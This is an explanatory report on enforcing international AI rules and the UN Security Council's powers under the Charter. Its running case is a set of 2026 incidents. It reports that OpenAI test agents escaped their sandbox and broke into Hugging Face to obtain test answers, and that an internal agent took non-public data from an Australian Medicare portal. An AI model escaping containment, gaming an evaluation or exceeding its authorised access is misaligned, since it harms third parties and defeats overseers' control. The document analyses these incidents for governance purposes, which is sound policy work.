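# Enforcing international AI rules without binding mechanisms, and the powers and limits of the UN Security Council

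## What it means for a rule to be binding, and for it to be enforced

International rules on artificial intelligence (AI) consist mostly of declarations, technical standards and promises by companies. Lawyers call such texts soft law because they state what governments and developers ought to do without creating a legal duty to do it. A binding rule creates a legal duty, as a treaty does for the states that have joined it. Whether a rule is binding is a separate question from whether anyone can enforce it. International AI rules can almost never be enforced, although governments and AI companies both say that the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, could endanger international security. People who want to change this often propose using the United Nations Security Council, because it can place legal duties on every UN member at once.

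### Legal force and enforcement

Enforcing a rule means detecting a breach, judging it and imposing a consequence. This is possible only if the rule is precise enough for someone to break. Suppose states wanted AI companies to report when their systems break into other people's computers. "Companies should be transparent about incidents" would not work, because almost any conduct complies with it. A hypothetical rule that "a company must tell the affected government within 72 hours of discovering the intrusion" would be precise enough, because a company that missed the deadline would clearly have broken it.

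Even with a rule like that, a breach is hard to detect. The 72 hours run from a moment that only the company can observe, so outsiders would need access to its logs or employees willing to talk. The company may reply that it was still checking the facts, and a court, regulator or committee whose judgment the parties accept then has to decide whether that is a valid excuse. Finally, a finding of breach has to have consequences for the company, such as a fine, a lost market or, at the weakest, bad publicity. Different institutions can do these jobs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check nuclear material, the agency's board decides whether a state has broken its commitments, and the Security Council can impose a penalty.

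Making a rule legally binding does not by itself provide a way to enforce it. It does give an injured state a claim to reparation, and ministries and courts often apply binding rules without being pressed to. But some binding rules are enforced and some are not, and the same is true of non-binding rules. Many treaties have neither inspectors nor a court, while some non-binding standards are closely monitored and carry real consequences for falling short.

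| Legal status | Enforcement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Enforced | A Security Council asset freeze, which states must apply while a sanctions committee monitors them |
| Binding | Not enforced | The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment against the United States over its covert war on Nicaragua, which Washington ignored |
| Not binding | Enforced | The anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental group whose public lists of deficient countries make banks wary of them |
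| Not binding | Not enforced | The norm that states should not knowingly let others launch wrongful cyber operations from their territory |

Nicaragua tried to get its judgment enforced. *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide from the independent research group Security Council Report, explains that Article 94 of the UN Charter lets a state that has won a case take an opponent that does not comply to the Security Council. The breach was easy to detect, since the US Congress had voted publicly to fund the Nicaraguan rebels, and the court had already ruled. In October 1986 eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling on the United States to comply, but the United States vetoed it.

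### The Security Council in brief

Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot serve two in a row. The Charter gives the Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security, and in Article 25 all UN members agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions. No other UN organ has that authority under the Charter, according to WFUNA and FACAMP's *Security Council Handbook* (2024), a guide for student simulations of the Council. A state can decline to join a treaty it dislikes, but it cannot opt out of a Council decision while it remains in the UN.

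Every Security Council decision needs nine votes in favour. Procedural decisions need nothing more, and Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* confirms that a permanent member's "no" does not stop them. Putting a subject on the agenda counts as procedural, so a permanent member cannot veto a meeting about AI, though it can veto a substantive decision that comes out of it. On all non-procedural questions, a negative vote from any of the five permanent members defeats the text. The United Nations' *Voting System* notes that all five have used this veto. Amending the Charter to remove it would require all five to ratify the change.

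A permanent member can abstain without vetoing a resolution. Article 27 of the Charter requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which reads as though all five must vote yes, but the Council adopted a looser reading early on. According to the website The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the British representative announced in August 1947 that he would abstain on a text about Indonesia and did not want this to count as a veto. The Council's president, from Syria, replied that members had long understood that abstention was not a veto, and nobody objected. A resolution with nine votes in favour therefore passes even if all five permanent members abstain, but one with fourteen in favour fails if the remaining member is permanent and votes no. A government that dislikes a text can let it through without endorsing it. Any seven members can also block a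 resolution together by withholding their votes.

A Security Council resolution may contain binding decisions, recommendations or both. When the Council tries to settle a dispute peacefully, it mostly makes recommendations, such as proposing terms to the parties. When it has found a threat to the peace and acts under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can decide on measures, such as sanctions, that every member must carry out. The Council does not have to say which article it is using, as Security Council Report points out, so lawyers look closely at whether a resolution uses "decides," which points to a duty, or a weaker verb such as "urges" or "recommends."

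A presidential statement is a formal text that all fifteen Council members agree to without a vote. Diplomats do not normally treat it as binding. Sievers and Daws (2016), in *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language*, argue that this is more a habit than a rule of law, because a decision's force depends on its content and not on the format in which the Council publishes it. The Charter refers only to "decisions". Their examples include a January 2015 statement in which the Council demanded that Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, release everyone it had abducted, including 276 schoolgirls. They concede that the Council puts most of its mandatory language in resolutions because so many people think resolutions carry more weight.

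The least formal format is the Arria-formula meeting, named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who began the practice in 1992. A Council member invites other members and outside speakers to discuss a subject, and the meeting produces no decision. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs lists it as informal in its glossary of Council terms, whereas an adoption is a formal public meeting at which members vote on a resolution or agree on a presidential statement. Ukraine used an Arria-formula meeting in March 2017 to raise hybrid warfare, including cyber operations.

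In the General Assembly, each of the 193 UN members has one vote and none has a veto. Its resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN budget, so it can express what most member states think about AI but can't oblige any state to act on it. The Assembly may draw the Security Council's attention to a dangerous situation, but under Article 12 it should not make recommendations on a dispute the Council is handling unless the Council asks.

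### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task through many steps of its own choosing, using other software. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, so it had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that the agents got out of their closed test environment and onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. The agents ran on several models, including a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since deactivated.

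Hugging Face's staff, using AI agents of their own, detected the intrusion and stopped it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the company's reconstruction, in which the intruding agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and were active inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to the tests. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI identified the agents as its own.

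Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, but the incident, in which one firm's software broke into the other, also had international connections. Hugging Face has French founders and users all over the world. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told the Security Council that his team had relied on a Chinese AI model for its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions, The Indian Express reported.

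The Australian case came first and more clearly crossed a border. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, also runs the site. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, a Reuters report, called the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

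The harm was small. The portal held no individual patient records, and OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the agent's contact with three other Australian sites appeared to be "entirely normal". He may have been wrong about one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline, based on documents the government later tabled in parliament, in which the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute.

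The Australian government was slow to learn of the intrusion. OpenAI had found it by 12 August, while looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face affair. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, using an email address meant for security tip-offs from the public. The agency didn't notice the message for almost 36 hours. Its security team confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard only nine days after the email arrived. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the matter public in New York on 23 September, the day the Council held a briefing on the dangers of frontier AI. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the month between discovery and notice "validating and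 investigating the facts". Under the hypothetical 72-hour rule, a judge would have had to decide whether that explanation was good enough. No such rule existed, and OpenAI acknowledged, according to the Israeli news site CTech, that no established standard governs what companies should disclose about such incidents.

Other governments besides Australia had an interest in the answer. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reported in late September that governments, universities and public agencies ran some of the affected websites, and that OpenAI would generally withhold their names. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed cases of their own. Each government's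 knowledge depended largely on what a foreign company found in its records and chose to pass on.

### Looking for the rule

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The description is fair, but criminal law cannot punish a program, so any case has to be against the company or the state where the company operates.

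International law places few direct obligations on companies. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which 72 states signed when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, requires the states that join it to criminalise deliberate unauthorised access in their own law. National prosecutors would then have to bring the case and prove intent, and OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend". Australia set up a task force to examine whether anyone had broken Australian law and whether that law suits AI agents. California has sued OpenAI under state law over the Hugging Face intrusion.

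A case against the United States would face a different obstacle, because holding a state responsible for a cyber operation requires showing a clear connection between the two. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) lists control, funding and operational support as possible connections, with awareness and tolerance of activity on the state's territory as the minimum. The General Assembly has endorsed a similar norm, but it is soft law and covers only what a state *knowingly* allows. OpenAI says it did not discover the Medicare intrusion until August, so it is hard to argue that Washington knew in June. The main problem in most cyber disputes, identifying who carried out the operation, does not arise here because the company came forward, but no link between the company and a state has been shown.

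Australia could still have taken the matter to the Security Council, since Article 35 of the UN Charter lets any member do so. A resolution critical of an American company would have needed nine votes and no American veto. Albanese instead complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Had anyone broken an international rule, and if so, which one, and who could have acted on the breach?

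## What governments have declared about AI risk, and what they have agreed to

Australia would have struggled to name an international AI rule that OpenAI had broken, because governments have written hardly any. Since 2023 they have warned about the dangers of AI at four summits, in the General Assembly and in the Security Council, and some of those warnings fit the break-ins of 2026 well. But they have agreed to very little that anyone could enforce, and their one treaty on AI probably would not have covered OpenAI's agents.

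### Four summits and a call for red lines

In November 2023 the British government hosted ministers and AI companies at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration there warning that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentional or not. They promised to study the risks together and to develop policies at home, but accepted that those policies might differ, so it is hard to see how a government could break the promise.

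In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the European Union were more specific. They listed capabilities that could pose severe risks, including a system's ability to evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards. They planned to have proposals ready by the next summit for shared thresholds, meaning levels of risk that a model should not cross without extra protection. Agreed thresholds might have become a rule precise enough for violations to be identified. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies also published voluntary commitments at the summit.

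The statement from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, contains no thresholds. About sixty countries signed it, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

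The American position had hardened by the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the US delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to an AFP report carried by the Daily Tribune (2026). The United States still endorsed the summit's closing declaration, as did China. Because the declaration was voluntary, endorsing it did not contradict the US rejection of global governance.

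In September 2025 over 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments for much more in the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, such as controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without human permission. They also wanted these red lines to be verifiable and governments to enforce them. With weeks to go before the deadline, governments are still discussing much broader principles. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to rally behind the idea that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Almost every government could agree to that, but they would then have to decide what counts as losing control. For example,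 they would have to decide whether it includes a case like that of OpenAI's agents, which got out of a test environment for a few days and were later shut down by people.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's General Debate of September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The count measures only attention to AI, since it includes speeches both for and against regulation. President Donald Trump used his speech to dismiss warnings about AI and promise that he would not "stifle growth". Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), a response from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

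### The Security Council's record

The Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023. James Cleverly, then British foreign secretary, chaired it and said AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life", as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported. China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned governments not to use it to censor or repress people. Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all.

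Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired another meeting in December 2024. In September 2025 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate, in which countries outside the Council can also speak. Senior officials used that week's UN meetings to call for closer scrutiny of AI and for international mechanisms to control it, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. France convened the briefing of 23 September 2026, and on 24 November the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an age of rapid technological change.

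These meetings depend largely on which country holds the Council's presidency, which passes to a different member each month. The president can choose the theme of a high-level meeting, and Britain, the United States, South Korea and France each chose AI. The next president may have other interests, so a good discussion in September does not commit anyone to following it up in October.

The Council has produced one agreed text in this area, a presidential statement on scientific developments and international security that all fifteen members accepted in October 2024, under Switzerland's presidency. The statement covers science in general, and in it the members agreed to consider such developments more systematically. A joint statement specifically about AI followed on 31 December 2025, the last day of Slovenia's two-year term. Slovenia initiated it and France, Denmark and Greece supported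 it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The four countries acknowledged significant risks from irresponsible use of AI. Their joint statement represents only their own views and is not an act of the Council.

As far as the public record shows, the Council has never adopted a resolution on AI itself. Bénin Web TV's *À l’ONU, OpenAI et Anthropic alertent sur une IA qui pourrait échapper* reported that the September 2026 briefing involved no vote or resolution.

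### What the briefers asked for in September 2026

The September briefing was the Council's first devoted to the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. Yoshua Bengio spoke first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

All four wanted better international reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents "significant to global security". Delangue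 went furthest, suggesting that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

These proposals would have had different effects in the Medicare case. Under Amodei's version, Services Australia might never have received a notice, because an intrusion that reached aggregate health statistics is arguably not significant to global security. Under Altman's, the notice would at least have gone to a monitored channel. Delangue's traces would have let outsiders check what the agent had touched and when, but would not have shown when the 72 hours began under the hypothetical rule.

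Altman and Amodei also asked for common standards for testing models. Altman wanted agreed ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, and said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe and under control. Amodei wanted evaluation and verification systems so that states could check whether others were keeping their commitments. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States have already banned biological weapons by treaty, so this ban would be easy to agree to but much harder to verify.

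Bengio wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, and Stanciuc reports that he called for licensing frontier AI. Licensing is the only one of these requests with a built-in penalty, because the licensing authority could refuse or withdraw a license. Bengio also rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Altman partly answered this by telling the Council that OpenAI had already slowed development on its own because of safety concerns, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*.

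Delangue was less alarmed than the others. He argued that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning the gap between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI, and said that describing AI in human terms or with images from science fiction frightened people unnecessarily. His company hosts openly shared models, so it would gain from the policy he recommended. The other two executives also had commercial interests, since established companies can usually afford to meet a testing standard more easily than new competitors can.

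Amodei told the Council that the risks were serious enough to concern it as well as economy and technology ministries. But the briefers did not ask for anything that only the Council can provide. Governments could set up incident reporting, testing standards or licensing through a treaty, national laws or, in part, a standards body. News accounts of the meeting mention no request for sanctions or for a resolution binding all states.

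### France, the United Kingdom and China

France has come closest among the permanent members to asking for enforcement. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the September meeting, said that the world had to regulate AI as it once had to regulate the atom. Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that he urged countries to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. After a video meeting hosted by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister on 30 October, he called for common rules and mechanisms to make sure people follow them, according to Sada El-Balad's *وزير الخارجية الفرنسي*. His call leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a country or company that did not comply.

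France also had to explain why the subject belonged in the Security Council. It argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks available to more people, and such attacks clearly concern international security. Before the meeting, a European diplomat made a different argument to Reuters, saying that loss of control falls "squarely within the Security Council's mandate" and that interacting algorithms might one day start a war (The Straits Times, *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*). The diplomat's argument fits the break-ins better because, unlike France's, it doesn't depend on someone deciding to misuse AI, although nothing that happened in 2026 came close to causing a war.

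Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that governments "cannot outsource to private companies the first duty of government" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He wanted rigorous testing of frontier models, more visibility into what the companies are doing, and stronger defences for when something goes wrong. He said the leading companies had already offered that visibility and now had to provide it. He hopes to work towards a single set of global principles and standards through the G20, the group of major economies, which the United Kingdom will chair in 2027. No country has a formal veto in the G20, but it works by consensus and cannot impose legal duties on anyone.

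China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was mainly concerned with who benefits from AI. According to dpa-AFX, he accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to preserve their technological lead and of forming cliques that split the world into incompatible technical standards. He said AI "should not become rich countries' and rich people's game". He wanted technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight, and invited other countries to join China's own initiative on global AI governance. He also promoted open-source AI, which would help poorer countries use advanced models and let outsiders examine them. But a developer cannot withdraw a model once it is public, so a rule that depended on withdrawing a dangerous model would be much harder to apply.

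### The American case against global governance

Kratsios based the American case to the Council on democracy. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, but by responsible companies and sovereign nations. He said Congress answers to American voters and would legislate for them, and he told other countries to do the same for their own people. He also said the technology's rapid progress was no reason to pause it or constrain it with new global structures.

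Washington also has strategic reasons. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) explains that the White House would rather keep American technology dominant than have transnational organisations write standards that Russia and China could shape. In New Delhi, Kratsios offered other governments an alternative to global rules, in which American companies would build AI infrastructure for them to own and control (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

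He also told the Council that, to address the risks, US officials were working with the leading companies to test new models, had set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities, and had clarified how existing criminal law applied to harmful uses of AI. The United States supports international discussion as long as it does not "drift toward global governance". It has also discussed with China how the two countries could notify each other about serious AI incidents.

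Bengio answered that no member of the Council could contain the threat alone, because it "does not respect the borders we defend". Altman, who runs one of the companies the American policy is meant to help, said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions by themselves. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes him as saying that governments accountable to their people had to shape those decisions and that, internationally, "this will require cooperation".

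The Medicare intrusion is a problem for Kratsios's argument. Australia can regulate the products that OpenAI sells to Australians, but the agent that entered the Medicare site was an internal one that OpenAI had not put on the Australian market. Australians could not vote for the American officials responsible for overseeing OpenAI, and their own parliament had little influence over how the company ran its research.

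Australia could get much of what it lacked in June without a global regulator or any other new international body if Congress required American companies to warn foreign governments about intrusions. The State Department official quoted by Nextgov saw value in coordinating on real-world harms, which might well include such warnings. Much of what the briefers asked for on incident reporting is therefore compatible with the American position. That position is incompatible with an international body that has authority over American companies, or a Council resolution that orders the United States to regulate them.

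### Russia's objection to the Council as a forum

Russia objects more to the Security Council as a forum than to the idea of international rules. Alexander Repkin, its deputy ambassador, told the September meeting that Western countries dominate the Council while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats. He said there was a high risk that the West would use the Council to impose a self-interested approach on other countries and entrench its lead in AI. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) gives his argument in detail. He also complained that Western states hold summits on the military use of AI without inviting most developing countries, and that France's paper for the meeting described AI only as a source of risk.

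Repkin wanted specialist bodies to address AI risks. For computer attacks carried out with AI, he proposed the Global Mechanism, a UN forum on information technology security open to all member states. For military AI, he pointed to the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. After years of slow talks, the group had adopted a report by consensus in early September, with a working definition of such weapons and parameters for human control over them. Repkin did not want the Council to undermine this progress. He thought each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control.

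Vasily Nebenzya, Russia's ambassador, added a more fundamental objection in October, during a Council debate on new technology and maritime security. He said that scientific advances threaten international peace only in the wrong hands, according to Podmoskovye Segodnya's *Небензя*. He also saw no convincing grounds for additional preventive limits on military AI. In the November debate, he argued that the UN Charter and existing international law remain as relevant as ever despite technological change, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*.

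Repkin is right about the permanent seats, since three of the five belong to Western countries and none belongs to an African or Latin American country. But Russia has a veto, so the West cannot pass an AI resolution through the Council if Russia opposes it. Countries with no seat on the Council have the most reason to worry.

His alternatives also have limits. The Geneva group deals with weapons, and OpenAI's agents were not weapons. The Global Mechanism could discuss the break-ins, but it works by consensus, so any participating state could block agreement. Nebenzya's idea of the wrong hands does not fit this case, because the agents' own developer was running them and did not intend the break-ins. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the November debate that the Council has "a special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace.

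### What exists outside the Council

The General Assembly has done more than the Council. In March 2024 it adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote, based on an American draft about safe and trustworthy systems. In August 2025 it created two permanent bodies, also without a vote. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty experts co-chaired by Bengio. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments and others discuss safety, the needs of developing countries and how to make national rules work together. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the day before the Dialogue's launch, the United States told the Security Council that it opposed this kind of governance.

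In September 2026 the panel published an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and concluded that the incident offered no assurance that people can reliably keep such agents under control. The account was useful because it gave governments a description of the incident from a source other than the companies involved. But the panel's job is to assess scientific evidence, and it has no power to demand a company's records or to decide that anyone has broken a rule.

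The General Assembly no longer agrees so easily on AI. In November 2026 its Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. The draft, which the full Assembly is due to consider in December, leaves out military uses and calls on states to protect human rights throughout an AI system's life. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) presented the result as a victory over Western opposition. Two months before the vote, Repkin had insisted in the Security Council that international dialogue on AI should rest on consensus.

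Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November Guterres asked states to go further by agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for verifying risks. He also asked them to work towards a framework with "credible and independent oversight", and wanted AI companies to be accountable, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are. Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026) reports that he wants states to create the framework within a year.

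The only treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. Signing does not oblige a state to carry out the treaty. The convention comes into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It was not yet in force by September 2025.

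States that join must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Each state can choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take other suitable measures. The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents were internal systems, and the agent in the Medicare case obtained statistics and file names, so a lawyer would have had trouble arguing that the convention covered that intrusion even if the United States had ratified it.

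| Instrument | Is it binding? | Does anyone detect breaches? | Does anyone judge them? | Is there a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Yes, for states that ratify it, once it is in force | States report on themselves and set up national oversight bodies | No international court; states discuss each other's progress and negotiate over disputes | None specified |
| General Assembly resolutions on AI | No | No | No | No |
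| UN scientific panel | No | It studies known incidents but cannot demand records | No | Publicity at most |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No | No | No | No |
| Summit declarations by governments | No | No | No | No |
| Security Council presidential statement of October 2024 | Not normally | No | No | No |

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, thinks people exaggerate the shortage of law. He said in an interview (Balasyan 2026, *Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе*) that most of the necessary legislation already exists in humanitarian law, human rights law and other binding agreements, and needs to be connected to AI. Applying existing law works best when a state uses AI itself, for example to choose targets in a war, because the state's duties are the same whatever tool it uses. It works less well for the break-ins, where a private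 company's system did something that neither the company nor its government had ordered.

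## What the UN Charter lets the Security Council do about a technology

The United Nations Charter is the most powerful existing law that might apply to the break-ins. Governments signed it in June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, but most of its rules on peace and security concern the effects of an act, whatever tool someone used. Article 2(4), for example, bans the threat or use of force against another state without naming any weapon. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that the Charter's rules on force apply "to any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed". Security Council Report describes the Charter as technology-neutral for this reason, and UN members have repeatedly agreed by consensus that it covers what states do in cyberspace.

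A government that wanted the Council to act on AI could therefore rely on the Charter's existing powers. It would need to show that a particular event or risk meets the conditions for the power it wants the Council to use, and those conditions are stricter for stronger powers.

### Opening an investigation

Article 24 gives the Council primary responsibility for peace and security, which is enough for it to debate AI. To do more, the Council needs one of the specific powers in later articles.

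The mildest of these is in Article 34, which lets the Council investigate a dispute, or a situation that could cause friction between countries or turn into a dispute. The situation has to be fairly specific, as de Souza Dias (2021) explains in *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. She thinks ransomware in general would probably be too broad, but that a single incident or a series of them would qualify. The Medicare intrusion easily meets this test because it happened on a known date and Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern", as The Straits Times reported. The Hugging Face intrusion is a weaker case because both companies are American, so a lawyer would have to show that it caused friction between governments.

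An investigation could have checked what Australia knew only from OpenAI, such as when the company discovered the intrusion. It could also have examined whether American officials had known. Australia has no seat on the Council in 2026, but under Article 31 the Council can let an affected state join the discussion without a vote. The Secretary-General can raise a matter himself under Article 99.

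The United States could probably have vetoed an investigation. The governments that sponsored the voting rules wanted to keep their veto over investigations because, as they declared in 1945, an investigation might start a chain of events ending in enforcement. But an exception in Article 27 might have helped Australia. It requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, the part of the Charter on peaceful settlement that includes Article 34.

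Australia would first have needed a dispute with the United States. De Souza Dias defines a dispute as a claim about law or fact that the other party opposes, but Albanese's known complaint was to a company. Australia could have claimed that the United States had failed to prevent its territory from being used to harm another state, and the United States would presumably have denied it. De Souza Dias argues that the United States and Russia could have had a dispute of this kind over the SolarWinds hack, discovered in 2020, even if Russia had no part in it. However, Council members have rarely enforced the duty to abstain, and it does not apply to votes under Chapter VII.

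### What counts as a threat to the peace

The Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can impose sanctions or authorise force. For AI, the realistic option is a threat to the peace, because the Council has found breaches of the peace only in armed confrontations, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and aggression usually means a serious military attack.

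The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", and the Council has stretched the term well beyond wars between states to cover terrorism, piracy and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It went further in September 2014, after Ebola had killed more than 2,000 people in West Africa. In resolution 2177, the Council determined that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was a threat to international peace and security. Council members feared that the epidemic would destabilise countries still recovering from civil war. They called on governments to lift travel restrictions and send medical help, but did not impose sanctions or cite Chapter VII.

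COVID-19 had killed about half a million people by 1 July 2020, when the Council adopted resolution 2532. This time it described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" international peace and security. That is the language of Chapter VI, although de Souza Dias notes that lawyers still debate how far the two thresholds differ. The United States and China had delayed the resolution for months by arguing over whether it should mention the World Health Organization.

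The Council may well have used weaker wording for COVID-19 than for Ebola because Washington and Beijing were blaming each other for the pandemic, whereas no permanent member had felt accused over Ebola. The number of deaths does not explain the difference. Security Council Report calls determinations of a threat to peace "fundamentally political rather than strictly legal". The Council is therefore free to treat AI as a threat, but it is hard to predict whether it would.

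The Ebola precedent is useful for AI because a virus has no intentions and does not belong to any state. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions of the company's models as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That description would help the United States in a case about state responsibility. But Article 39 does not require a link to any government, so the Council could find a threat without accusing anyone of causing it deliberately.

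The small amount of harm is a bigger obstacle. De Souza Dias finds that even the Council's broadest determinations had at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violence or material harm, and she is unsure whether harm to data alone would be enough. The Medicare intrusion harmed only data, and the Council has not found a threat to the peace even after much worse cyber operations. In 2017 the NotPetya malware shut down automatic sensors at Chernobyl, so staff had to monitor radiation by hand, and in 2021 criminals disrupted a major oil pipeline in the United States.

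She considers attacks on the software supply chain better candidates, because one corrupted component can reach many organisations, including hospitals and power stations. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents were also involved in an incident in May 2026 at RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If an agent put destructive code into a package that hospitals used, the Council would have much better grounds for a finding than it had in the Medicare case.

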